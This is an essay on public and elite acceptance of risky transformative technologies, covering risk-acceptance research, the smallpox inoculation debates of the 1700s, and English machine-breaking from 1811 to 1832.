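# Public and elite attitudes toward accepting risky transformative technology

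## What it means for a society to accept a risky technology

A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society lives or works, as steam power did. Many have also been dangerous, sometimes to people who had no part in choosing them. Societies have welcomed some, fought others, and tolerated many that few people liked. When does a society let such a technology go ahead, and who decides? Does the hope of a more equal and happier life make people more willing to accept the risk?

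Acceptance means willingness to let a technology go ahead despite its known or suspected risk, even grudgingly and without enthusiasm. A man who dislikes the chemical works at the end of his street, but votes to keep it open because half the town works there, has accepted it. It is harder to say whether a neighbour has accepted it if he never heard about the danger, or if he heard about it and objected without success. Someone who only counts the households that stayed would count all three as acceptance.

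The public and elites may also differ in their willingness to accept a technology. The public are the people with no special part in building, funding or governing it. Elites are people with unusual influence over it, such as scientists, executives, officials and clergy. Who counts as elite depends on the technology. A bishop may have great influence in a dispute over a medical practice and none over where a power station is built. Elites also often disagree with one another. Because elites have more influence than the public, a country can adopt a technology that its public would have refused, or go without one that its public wanted.

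A utopian ideal is a picture of a far better society that people use as a goal. The ideals most directly relevant to risk are equality and collective well-being, in which a technology ends poverty or drudgery for everyone instead of making a few people rich. In theory, such an ideal should make people willing to take more risk, because the potential benefit is larger. Testing this requires a measure of how much risk people find acceptable, and the two measures researchers have are both seriously flawed.

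### Judging by what people do

Revealed preference is what people's actual choices suggest they accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the idea to whole technologies in *Social benefit versus technological risk*. He reasoned that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms through trial, error and correction. If so, the death rate from an established technology is roughly the rate people will tolerate. Starr therefore took deaths from national accident records, put a money value on the benefits of each activity, and plotted the deaths against the benefits.

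*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists the patterns that Chauncey Starr drew from his charts of risk and benefit. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the third power of benefit (R ∝ B³), so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as deadly. People also seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease. As car travel spread to nearly everyone, its death rate settled just below that level.

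A sport might kill one in ten thousand of its players each year. By Starr's thousandfold estimate, a power station that brought people the same benefit would be equally acceptable only if it killed no more than one in ten million of its neighbours each year.

Some readers mistook Starr's historical description for a recommendation. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford scientist and newspaper columnist, thought Starr was using the deaths from coal and oil power as a target for nuclear plants. In a letter from UCLA (1970), Starr protested that he had made "no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He wrote that he had described a historical balance, and had counted deaths only as the first phase of a study that ought to include disabilities and other costs. He was right to distinguish description from recommendation, because the fact that a society has lived with a certain number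 of deaths does not by itself show that the number was a good one.

Other people kept citing Starr's figures as if they were laws of behaviour, often without his caveats. That worried Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen, who were working in Austria on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a systems-analysis institute. They refitted the curves to Starr's own data by computer. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones it rose with about the sixth power, so a doubling of benefit went with some sixty-four times the risk. The second curve rested on three points, because the fourth, natural hazards, had no associated benefit and Starr had placed it arbitrarily. The slopes differ so much that the curves cross, and there is no single ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk. The gap between the curves shrinks nearly twentyfold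 each time benefit doubles on the way to the crossing.

Starr's inputs were also imprecise. He valued electric power at about $1,000 a year per American because he reasoned that national income would fall by about that much without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's recorded output and got about $100 at most. Starr had also used miners' wages as evidence for the cubic relationship, but Otway and Cohen found that the relationship was nearly linear once they subtracted the two dollars an hour that miners earned for the work apart from its danger. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in acceptance, so their criticism undermines Starr's number but not the direction of his finding.

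A death rate is not evidence of consent, which is a worse problem than the arithmetic. As Otway and Cohen pointed out, people respond to risk as they perceive it, often with poor information, and accident statistics don't record what people knew at the time. Starr himself acknowledged that authorities and dogma can sway the public's acceptance of involuntary risks, so a steady death toll may show only that elites were persuasive, or that the people who were dying had nowhere to complain. The method also requires an accident record, which a technology that nobody has built yet doesn't have. Records of older technologies are a doubtful guide, because technology keeps changing the society whose preferences the analyst is trying to infer.

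### Judging by what people say

The alternative is to measure stated preference, which is what people say they would accept when asked. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to do this with some rigour in 1978. They recruited seventy-six people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure almost unchanged in 2013 with an online sample of Americans, and they describe it in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

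Each participant rated thirty activities and technologies, including swimming, smoking, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only the benefit to society and others only the risk of death. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky or beneficial as the lowest. All participants then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level of risk. In the 2013 sample, for instance, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and the participants who had judged risk wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

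In 1978, half of these judgments were that the item should be safer, and only a tenth were that it could be riskier. This counts against Starr's use of existing risks as a stand-in for accepted ones. The two methods did agree weakly on another point. The more benefit people saw in an activity, the more risk they would accept from it, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups, where 1 would be a perfect match.

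The best-known result came from the last part of the study. Participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or after a delay
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread in the gut
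- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Ratings on the nine scales overlapped heavily. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced them to two dimensions that accounted for 80 percent of the variation. One is dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, deadly and horrible to think about. The other is unfamiliarity, which psychologists usually call "unknown risk". It describes hazards that are new, have delayed effects, and are poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. Nuclear power scored very high on both dimensions, which helps explain why it often feels more dangerous than driving, even though car crashes kill and injure many more people. In later work by the same researchers, lack of control and an unequal division of risks and benefits also correlated with dread, so fairness may be part of how dangerous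 a technology feels.

In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found nearly the same ranking of the thirty items as the earlier study, and much the same two dimensions. They did not find the earlier link between benefit and acceptable risk, as the correlations were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but judged, on average, that their risk could stay about where it was. The less known a hazard was, the lower participants rated its present risk and the lower the risk they would accept from it. The second finding follows partly from the first, since the acceptable level was calculated by dividing the perceived one. The two studies' results conflict on whether people tolerate more risk for a larger benefit, and neither is strong evidence, since the earlier had seventy-six participants and the later seventy-five.

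The main objection to stated preference is that people give up nothing by answering, which would be true even with ten thousand participants. Someone who tells a researcher that motorcycles ought to be twice as safe loses no money or pleasure by saying so, and may still ride one. Many people also have no view on the acceptable risk of food colouring until a researcher asks for one, so the question itself partly shapes their answer. The instructions in both studies acknowledged the difficulty, warning participants that they faced "a difficult, if not impossible, task", though one similar to voting on a law about nuclear power or handguns.

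### Why large benefits tend to go with small risks

Both methods treat risk and benefit as separate quantities that a person weighs against each other. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, gave a reason to doubt this. People who judge an activity high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. One would expect the opposite pattern in the activities themselves, since useful ones such as surgery can be dangerous, and most that are dangerous and useless should die out. Alhakami and Slovic found the inverse relationship robust under two different measures and connected it to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who favor a technology see much benefit and little risk in it, while opponents see the reverse.

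Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people first get a quick sense that a thing is good or bad, which psychologists call "affect", and then use it to judge both risk and benefit. If so, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit should grow stronger when people have no time to analyse, and it did in an experiment under time pressure. The thirty-item studies of 1978 and 2013 found no significant relation between the two, but in those studies one group judged the risks and another judged the benefits, which may have left less room for one person's feelings to influence both answers.

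In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 people in Germany rate statements about AI. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how positively people valued each statement, with benefit counting for more. This result is hard to interpret because people may have weighed risk and benefit carefully, or they may have had a single feeling about each statement and expressed it in their ratings of risk, benefit and value.

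The promise of a utopia might persuade people to take a risk they see clearly, or it might equally make the risk look smaller than it is. People accept the technology in both cases, but they make an informed choice to accept the danger only in the first.

### How to read a poll

Suppose a company wants to make cheap fuel from seawater by a process that has a small chance of poisoning the bay. Of 1,000 townspeople, 300 firmly want the plant, 250 firmly oppose it and 450 are undecided. One pollster asks whether the town should allow the plant, offers "don't know" as an answer, and finds 30 percent in favour, 25 percent against and 45 percent undecided. A second pollster drops "don't know" and begins the question by mentioning the cheap fuel. Now 300 of the undecided say yes and 150 say no, so the poll shows the town in favour by 60 percent to 40. A third pollster also drops "don't know" but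 begins with the risk to the bay. The undecided split the other way, and the poll shows the town against by 55 percent to 45, although people's settled opinions are the same in all three polls.

A forced choice can also distort results by leaving out the answer some people would prefer. If the only options are to build the plant this year or ban it for good, people who want ten years of tests first must pick something they don't believe. The exact wording and the list of permitted answers therefore matter more than the headline percentage. A question about worry also doesn't measure acceptance, because a person can be worried about the plant and still want the town to allow it. This distinction matters a good deal in polls on advanced AI.

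### Five questions for any case

Accident records and surveys leave out the circumstances in which people accepted or refused a technology, but asking five questions recovers most of them. One is who gains from the technology and who bears the risk. A skier gets the enjoyment and takes the risk, but a village below a dam may bear the risk while a distant city gets the electricity. A promise that everyone will share the benefits is partly a promise to close that gap. Another question is who decides. If a ministry or firm chose the dam's site and the villagers learned of it from the surveyors, the dam shows what some elites accepted but very little about the public's views.

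Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on whether a person can opt out, which is a matter of degree. Nobody has to own a car, but in many towns a person without one cannot get to work, and pedestrians face traffic whether or not they own one.

A society may not be able to undo its choice. Starr relied on a process of trial, error and correction, which works only if the error leaves people able to correct it. A town can close a fuel plant, and the bay may recover, but the town has far less power over something that spreads by itself once released. Correction would be impossible if a technology killed everyone.

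## Smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century

In several European cities of the eighteenth century, smallpox caused about one death in thirteen. Most of its victims were children, and it left many survivors scarred or blind. Survivors were immune for life, so inoculators deliberately infected healthy people by putting fluid from a smallpox pustule into a shallow cut in the arm. This caused real smallpox, but the illness was usually much milder than a case caught from another person, and it gave the same lifelong immunity. People in China, the Ottoman Empire and parts of Africa practised inoculation before Britain and its colonies took it up in the 1720s.

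Inoculation could kill the patient, and anyone who came near an inoculated child might catch smallpox in its natural, more deadly form. Vaccination, which the English doctor Edward Jenner published in 1798, could not spread smallpox because it used cowpox, a related infection that is mild in humans. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox* (1811), a letter to a London medical journal, describes a case from 1796 in which a couple who kept a shop in a small court had their child inoculated. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight of them died. In Starr's terms, the parents had taken a voluntary risk and imposed an involuntary one on everyone else in the court.

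### Boston, 1721

Cotton Mather, a prominent Boston minister, learned of inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he held in slavery. When Mather asked whether he had ever had smallpox, Onesimus answered yes and no. He said he had undergone an operation in Africa that gave him a touch of the disease and would protect him for good, and he showed Mather the scar. In 1716 Mather described this to the Royal Society, London's scientific academy, which had already published a similar report from Turkey.

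Smallpox returned to Boston in the spring of 1721 after nearly twenty years. Mather urged the town's medical men to try inoculation, and Zabdiel Boylston, a successful surgeon and apothecary, agreed. Boylston first inoculated his own young child, an enslaved man named Jack, and Jack's two-year-old son, having made the decision for all three.

William Douglass, the only man in Boston with a university degree in medicine, led the opposition to inoculation. His best argument was that Zabdiel Boylston was spreading a deadly infection based on travellers' tales, without a careful trial. He also argued that Africans were liars whose testimony proved nothing. Arthur Boylston (2008), in *Zabdiel Boylston (1679/80-1766)*, adds two less scientific motives. Douglass was a newcomer competing with Zabdiel Boylston for paying smallpox patients, and he seems to have allied himself with a political faction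 that disliked both the royal government and the ministers.

The selectmen, who ran the town, forbade Boylston to repeat the experiment, according to Today in Science History, and opponents accused him of blasphemy, but he carried on. James Franklin's newspaper mocked the ministers in verse as men who "Pray hard against Sickness, yet preach up the POX!" (reprinted in Historic Bostons' *ANTI-VAXXERs and the smallpox debate of 1721*). Someone threw a crude grenade with a threatening note attached through a window of Mather's house, according to Vaccine History's *Boston Smallpox Epidemic* (2012).

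Elites were thus divided in an unexpected way, with leading clergymen supporting the new procedure and the best-qualified physician trying to stop it. The public was mostly hostile at first, but one eyewitness account suggests that the disease itself changed some minds. John Osborne, a sea captain who lived in Roxbury, a mile outside Boston, reported that the minister there introduced inoculation against the wishes of most of his parishioners. Whole families came forward after thirteen heads of households caught smallpox naturally and all thirteen died. Osborne and his wife had been inoculated, so he was hardly neutral, but his account fits what happened elsewhere.

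By the time Douglass and his allies made Boylston promise to stop, the epidemic was over. When smallpox returned in 1730, Douglass offered inoculation to his own patients.

### What the Boston deaths could prove

Zabdiel Boylston published his results in London in 1726. James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* sets out his counts:

| Boston, 1721–22 | Cases | Deaths | Rate |
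|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smallpox | 5,759 | 844 | about 1 in 7 |
| Inoculated smallpox | 282 | 6 | 1 in 47 |

By these figures, natural smallpox was 6.9 times as deadly as inoculation. However, people were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the groups differed in some ways that would raise this ratio and others that would lower it.

Critics complained that inoculators chose healthy patients and turned away pregnant women and the sick. If so, many of the patients they accepted might have survived natural smallpox too. The charge fits English practice better than Boston's. James Jurin, a physician and secretary of the Royal Society, noted in *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotes-Worth* (1722) that the New England operators had accepted the old, the weak and women in childbed. He printed Osborne's account of five of the deaths. One man was already so infirm that his friends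 expected him to die. A housekeeper broke out in a full rash on the third day, so she had probably caught smallpox before the operation. A servant lay neglected in a cold upstairs room because the rest of the household was also ill. Cases like these make inoculation look more dangerous than it was.

Other differences make inoculation look safer than it was. People who sought out a surgeon probably had better nursing than the average victim. The natural cases also include everyone who fell ill in October 1721, when 411 people died and nurses must have been hard to find. Still, selection would have to account for a sevenfold difference in death rates to explain the result away, and Jurin's English data supported the same conclusion. By 1726 he had records of 624 inoculated people, of whom 13, or 1 in 48, had died.

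The comparison also leaves out the chance that a healthy person will never catch smallpox. Opponents said it was madness to take a certain risk to avoid an uncertain one. Jurin answered them with London's burial records. Over forty-two years, smallpox had caused 65,079 of 903,798 burials, or about one in fourteen, and the total included people who had never caught it. After he removed infants who died of other causes before they were likely to catch smallpox, the risk of eventually dying of it came to about two in seventeen. Inoculation was several times safer than that, even at Boston's death rate.

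None of this accounts for neighbours whom inoculated patients may have infected. Douglass claimed that inoculation had sped up the epidemic. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* (1811) reports that he pointed to the previous outbreak, nineteen years earlier, which had spread slowly and killed fewer than 400 people, with 80 deaths in the worst month. But Boston's population had increased by more than half since then, and a generation had grown up without immunity. Smallpox had also reached most parts of the town before Boylston had inoculated more than a few people. Inoculated patients may well have infected some bystanders in 1721, but inoculation can't have been the main cause of nearly 6,000 cases.

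### Bernoulli's calculation

Jurin compared the chances of dying but did not account for when the deaths would occur. Inoculation, if it killed, did so within weeks, while a person who declined it might die of smallpox years later or not at all. In 1754 the French scholar La Condamine told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the choice was a mathematical problem of comparing risks. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli worked on this problem in a paper he presented there in 1760. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) explains his method.

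Bernoulli wanted to compare two imaginary populations, one exposed to smallpox as usual and one in which everybody had been through inoculation at birth. He started from a table of deaths by age that the astronomer Edmond Halley had made for the city of Breslau, and he assumed 1,300 births. Then he made three assumptions about smallpox:

- nobody catches it twice
- each year it infects one in eight of the people who have not had it (1/n, with n = 8)
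- it kills one in eight of those it infects (1/m, with m = 8)

He gave the last two rates the same value at every age, because the records did not give the ages of smallpox victims.

Halley's table gave him the number of people still alive at each age, which he called ξ. He needed to know how many of these had never had smallpox, s. Other diseases killed both groups at the same rate, so they dropped out of the ratio between s and ξ, and he did not have to estimate them separately. At age x the result is:

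s = mξ / ((m − 1)e^(x/n) + 1)

At age five, for example, 732 of the original 1,300 children are alive. The formula gives 416 who have never had smallpox, so the other 316 have had it and survived. *Table I of Daniel Bernoulli* works this out for each year of childhood. Between the fourth and fifth birthdays, an average of about 450 children were still at risk. One in eight of them, or 56, caught smallpox, and one in eight of those, or 7, died. Another 21 children died of other causes. Over a lifetime, smallpox accounted for about one death in thirteen. This matched the records of several cities, which gave Bernoulli some reason to trust his two guesses of one in eight.

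Next he calculated how many people would survive if no one died of smallpox and other diseases killed at the ordinary rate. About 700 of the 1,300 would be alive at age sixteen, instead of 622. Life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months, a gain of 3 years 2 months.

That gain assumes that inoculation kills nobody. Deaths from inoculation come almost at once, so Bernoulli subtracted them from the starting number. If the procedure kills one baby in 200, the average lifespan falls by 0.5 percent, or less than two months, and the gain is still about three years. At Boston's rate of 1 in 47, the gain would be about two and a half years. Bernoulli thought the true risk was below one percent and concluded that inoculation was plainly worthwhile. In Bernoulli and Blower's (2004) translation, *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, he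 asked only that on such a question "no decision shall be made without all the knowledge" that a little calculation could supply.

### D'Alembert's reply

Jean d'Alembert, a leading French mathematician, answered Bernoulli at the Academy in November 1760. He favoured inoculation but did not think Bernoulli had shown why any particular person should accept it.

One of d'Alembert's objections to Bernoulli's model was the lack of data. The chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it surely varied with age, and he thought an elaborate model was premature until someone had measured them. Bernoulli had admitted that using the same rates for all ages was a simplification.

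D'Alembert's deeper objection was to using average lifespan as the measure. If half the people in a village died today and the rest lived another sixty years, the average would be thirty years, the same as if everyone lived thirty years and then died. D'Alembert used an example of this form and asked why anyone should value the two cases equally. Bernoulli's own figures illustrate the problem more clearly. If inoculation immediately killed one newborn in ten, average life would be 26 years 9 months, slightly longer than with no inoculation. Such a policy would be an improvement by this measure, which leaves out something most parents care about.

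D'Alembert also asked whether a person in his thirties, in the best part of life, would run a 1 in 200 risk of dying within weeks for the sake of a few extra years in old age. This misread the result, because the gain of three years was an average. Most people gained nothing from the removal of smallpox, while the one in thirteen whom it would have killed gained about forty years each. Bernoulli's rates also imply that a person who has never had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it each year (a one in eight chance of catching it, times a one in eight chance of dying if infected). At that rate, about four months of waiting is as dangerous as an operation with a 1 in 200 risk of death. D'Alembert could fairly repeat his complaint about the data, since nobody knew whether those rates held for adults. The same doubt about risking death now for a longer future arises again with the philosopher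 Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) to risky surgery.

D'Alembert made a stronger argument when he distinguished the state's choice from a father's. A state that inoculates 20,000 children and loses 100 can expect to save many more than 100 later, and which children die makes no difference to its calculation. Bernoulli reasoned much like this in 1760 when he noted that a child who died before sixteen had cost society its upkeep and repaid nothing. But a father who agrees to inoculate his only son has helped to kill him if the boy dies, and good statistics will not console him, whereas if he refuses and smallpox kills the boy years later, he can call it fate. This explains why a loving father might refuse, but it does not make refusal safer for the son.

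D'Alembert never denied that inoculation benefited society. He wanted the state to collect better records and, as *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) notes, to compensate the families of people whom inoculation killed, or give them memorial medals. That proposal deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it treats those deaths as a loss suffered for everyone else's benefit. The mathematicians Condorcet and Laplace both saw merit in his argument, according to *Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024).

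Bernoulli was right about policy, given the figures he had. D'Alembert was right that a gain in average lifespan is not by itself a reason for an individual to consent. Neither Bernoulli's calculation nor the dispute over the average dealt with contagion. Bernoulli compared a world without inoculation to one where every newborn is inoculated. In real towns only some people were inoculated, and they could infect those who were not.

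### Prisoners, charity children and princesses

In London, the first people to run the risk of inoculation were those least able to refuse it. After one of her daughters nearly died of smallpox, Caroline, Princess of Wales, wanted to protect the others. Hans Sloane, the royal physician who supervised the trial that followed, describes it in *An Account of Inoculation*, written in 1736. Caroline asked for six condemned criminals in Newgate prison to be spared so that the surgeon Charles Maitland could try inoculation on them. He inoculated three men and three women on 9 August 1721. They had volunteered to avoid being hanged, and Chamayou's *Podłe ciała* reports that they shook with fear during the operation. All six survived and were pardoned.

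Sceptics said the prisoners had caught only chickenpox and would not be immune. Sloane and a colleague therefore paid one of them to go to Hertford, where smallpox was raging, to nurse a patient and share the patient's bed. The former prisoner stayed well. Caroline then obtained half a dozen charity children from the parish of St James's for another trial. One of them had already had smallpox and hid it to get the reward.

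Caroline asked Sloane about inoculating the princesses only after the charity children had been inoculated. He would not advise for or against it, because he was unwilling to experiment on "patients of such importance to the public", though he had shown no such reluctance with the charity children. Caroline decided to go ahead. When Sloane warned George I that something unforeseen might happen, the king replied that people had also died from bleeding and ordinary medicines, however careful their doctors were. The princesses were inoculated and recovered.

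The royal example made inoculation easier to defend. Jurin dedicated his 1724 report, *An Account of the Success of Inoculating the Small Pox*, to Caroline, and wrote that her favour would protect him from censure. There is less evidence that her example swayed the public. Jurin knew of 182 inoculations in England by late 1722 and 624 by 1726, in a country of several million people. Thomas Nettleton, a doctor in Yorkshire, performed a third of the first 182. He had heard of the Newgate trial but began because smallpox was spreading around him. In 1736 Sloane still complained that "unreasonable prejudices" held the practice back. In France, Voltaire and other famous writers campaigned for inoculation, but ThatsMaths' *The End of Smallpox* (2012) notes that it did not become common there even after Bernoulli's paper.

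Catherine the Great of Russia went further than Caroline, because she risked her own life. In 1768 she brought the English physician Thomas Dimsdale to St Petersburg, where he inoculated her and then her son and heir, Paul. Both recovered, and members of the nobility followed her example. The case is good evidence that a ruler can make a frightening procedure acceptable at court, but weaker evidence about the attitudes of ordinary Russians, who did not have her medical care. Operators had already used inoculation in several Siberian towns in the 1730s and 1740s. Dimsdale later opposed a plan to inoculate the London poor in their own homes, because he thought it would endanger the people around them.

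Elites could also make inoculation compulsory instead of persuading people to accept it. The governors of London's Foundling Hospital, which took in abandoned children, ordered inoculation for every child who was not already immune. George Washington required it of his soldiers in 1777.

### Neighbours and the right to refuse

The best record of how far a whole town came to accept inoculation comes from Boston. Gale's *Historical Memoirs, Relating to the Practice of Inoculation for the Small Pox* (1765) gives figures for three epidemics there. Its totals for 1721 differ slightly from Boylston's.

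| Year | Natural cases | Deaths | Inoculated | Deaths | Inoculated as share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1721 | 5,989 | 844 | 286 | 6 | 5% |
| 1730 | about 4,000 | about 500 | under 400 | 12 | 9% |
| 1752 | 5,544 | 514 | 2,113 | 30 | 28% |

By 1792 the share had reached 97 percent (8,114 of 8,346 cases), according to a state report cited in Leverson's *The Bugaboo of Small-Pox* (1897). Leverson fiercely opposed vaccination and quoted the figure to blame doctors for the epidemic, but it is also a sign of how ordinary the procedure had become.

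Some of the people in the last column of the table chose inoculation only because others had chosen it first, so that rise does not purely reflect growing consent. In the first three months of 1752, smallpox killed five people in Boston. In April, after many inoculated patients had broken out in pustules, it killed 119, and in May it killed 205. US Deadly Events' *1752 — Early in year through at least Summer, Small-Pox Epidemic, Boston, MA* quotes Benjamin Franklin, James's younger brother, who wrote that the inoculated had spread the disease faster among "those who did not chuse Inoculation". The timing does not prove this, because epidemics often speed up on their own. But once hundreds of neighbours were infectious, a family that disliked inoculation had to undergo it, leave town, or stay and face a greater danger.

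Connecticut tried to settle the conflict by law. The colony first permitted inoculation hospitals but left local overseers to regulate them. Some patients grew bored and left while still infectious, and people they met caught smallpox and died. The assembly then banned inoculation. Anyone inoculated in another colony had to wait twenty days before coming home or pay a fine of twenty pounds. They also owed triple damages to anybody they infected, even after the wait. Benjamin Gale, a Connecticut doctor, called the restrictions "an invasion of the natural rights of mankind". He nonetheless wanted isolated hospitals and strict rules to protect people who did not want inoculation or could not afford it.

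Cost made the unfairness worse. A merchant could pay for inoculation, while a poorer neighbour could not and might catch smallpox from him. In 1768 a crowd in Norfolk, Virginia, invaded a plantation where inoculated families were staying and drove them to the pest house, where the town isolated infectious patients. About five years later, townspeople from Marblehead, Massachusetts, burned down a private inoculation hospital on a nearby island. These crowds may have overestimated the danger, and politics played a part in Norfolk, but they had a real grievance because others were endangering their lives without asking them.

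The promise of a better society did little to persuade the public. Families in Roxbury accepted inoculation after they had watched thirteen of their neighbours die. Bernoulli appealed to the well-being of the human race and Gale to a more populous empire, but these arguments were aimed at academies and governments. Nobody promised greater equality, and inoculation tended to increase inequality while it was expensive and inoculated people could infect others.

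## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Between 1811 and 1832, English workers destroyed more than two thousand machines that let employers do the same work with fewer or lower-paid people. The machines could push workers into poverty, in years when bad harvests had made bread expensive, while the machines' owners and their customers gained. The people who lost work had little say, since few of them could vote for the Parliament that decided the matter.

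The first attacks, in 1811 and 1812, took place in three textile districts. The attackers signed their letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice who had smashed his stocking frame with a hammer. Newspapers called them Luddites, a word that now suggests a blind hatred of technology. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) shows that workers in the three districts faced different machines and had different demands.

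### What the Luddites broke and what they spared

In Nottinghamshire, framework knitters made stockings on hand-worked frames, which most of them rented. They accepted the frame itself, an old machine on which their living depended, and had long accepted wider frames for making pantaloons. They objected to using the wide frames to make flat cloth for cheap stockings. Merchants called hosiers had workers cut up this cloth and sew it into stockings known as "cut-ups". These were poor goods that gave the trade a bad name, and they took so little skill that hosiers could hire women and barely trained apprentices at lower rates.

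The protest began early in 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise, and in March a crowd smashed fifty frames there, by Randall's count. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* puts the number at sixty-three and gives a total of more than 800 frames broken by 1812. At one house in Bulwell in November 1811, attackers broke all the wide frames but left the standard ones alone. They also wrecked the furniture in revenge for a comrade the defenders had shot dead.

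Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812* reprints the knitters' terms. The knitters would destroy frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the agreed price, and frames whose operators were not paid in coin. They claimed that a royal charter from Charles II gave the trade this right. Hosiers who met the terms could keep their frames. When some silk hosiers raised the workmen's pay by sixpence a pair, the workmen published an address thanking them and naming the firms that had signed, which implied that these firms' property was now safe. Luddites also broke some frames because women were working them.

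Compromise was harder in Yorkshire, where the new shearing frame threatened to abolish the trade of the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. The croppers had asked Parliament to uphold old laws restricting machinery, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. At Honley, a master named James Brook had dismantled his one shearing frame out of fear. The Luddites smashed it anyway but did not touch his hand shears. By April 1812 most small workshops had given up the frames, but the large mills had not. That month, an attack on William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds failed, and two attackers were fatally wounded. Later in April, gunmen murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

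Cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire first tried to negotiate limits on the use of steam-powered looms, then attacked the looms during a wave of food riots and political protest. On 24 April 1812, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 of the looms.

Much of the public in these districts sided with the machine-breakers. Nottingham's town clerk complained that he could hardly find a knitter who was not "heart and soul" in the cause. Seven people died when troops fought the crowd after an attack on a mill at Middleton, and only two of them were cotton workers. The others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

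### Parliament and the army

Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation (forced exile to a penal colony) when the government proposed the death penalty instead in February 1812. Hansard records the debate in the House of Lords, where the poet Lord Byron used his first speech to attack the bill. He had just been in Nottinghamshire and blamed the unrest on hunger and a war that had ruined trade. He mocked the idea that workers should rejoice at improvements that left them to starve, though he conceded that the wide frames might have done no harm in better times. Lord Holland objected on practical grounds. He argued that the authorities already struggled to catch offenders, and that neighbours would be even less willing to inform if their evidence could lead to a hanging. Nottingham's town clerk, who opposed the Luddites, had heard the same from his own informants.

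The Lord Chancellor replied that the rioters were mistaken, because the improvements benefited them. The Earl of Lauderdale agreed with him about machinery but still opposed the bill to make machine-breaking punishable by death. A motion to delay the bill failed by 32 votes to 17.

*The Frame Breaking Act*, dated 20 March 1812, set the death penalty for destroying stocking or lace frames, or for breaking into a building to do so. Anyone who had another person's frame in their house had to report damage to the owner within twenty-four hours and give evidence to a magistrate within forty-eight. The Act was due to expire in March 1814. By December 1813, according to Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill*, the Commons was considering transportation for life as the penalty.

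The knitters also petitioned Parliament to regulate the trade, gathering more than 10,000 signatures within days. The Lords rejected the resulting bill in a single afternoon that July. Lauderdale, who had opposed the death penalty, argued that a minimum wage would only lead masters to discharge workers whenever trade was slack (reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary, 2012).

The government sent in the army. Randall cites an estimate that perhaps 35,000 soldiers, including militia, were available to deal with the disorder. Magistrates ran spies and probably tortured suspects. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* notes that the authorities hanged seventeen men in January 1813 after trials at York. Historians still argue about whether ministers had reason to fear a revolution. E. P. Thompson thought Luddism came close to insurrection, while Malcolm Thomis saw a calculated industrial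 tactic. Randall finds both, in a mix that varied by place and month. The quiet that followed the repression is poor evidence that workers consented to the machines, and in Lancashire it did not last. In April 1826 crowds there destroyed about a thousand power looms in a few days, and troops shot several people dead at Chatterton.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

A later wave of machine-breaking took place on farms. In winter, labourers had threshed grain by hand, using flails to separate it from its husks, and this work could supply half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest. The rioters sent letters in the name of "Captain Swing".

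Labourers had other grievances. The harvest was poor, and landowners had enclosed common land where the poor once kept animals. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses data on 9,674 parishes to estimate how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, usually for farms being sold or leased, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

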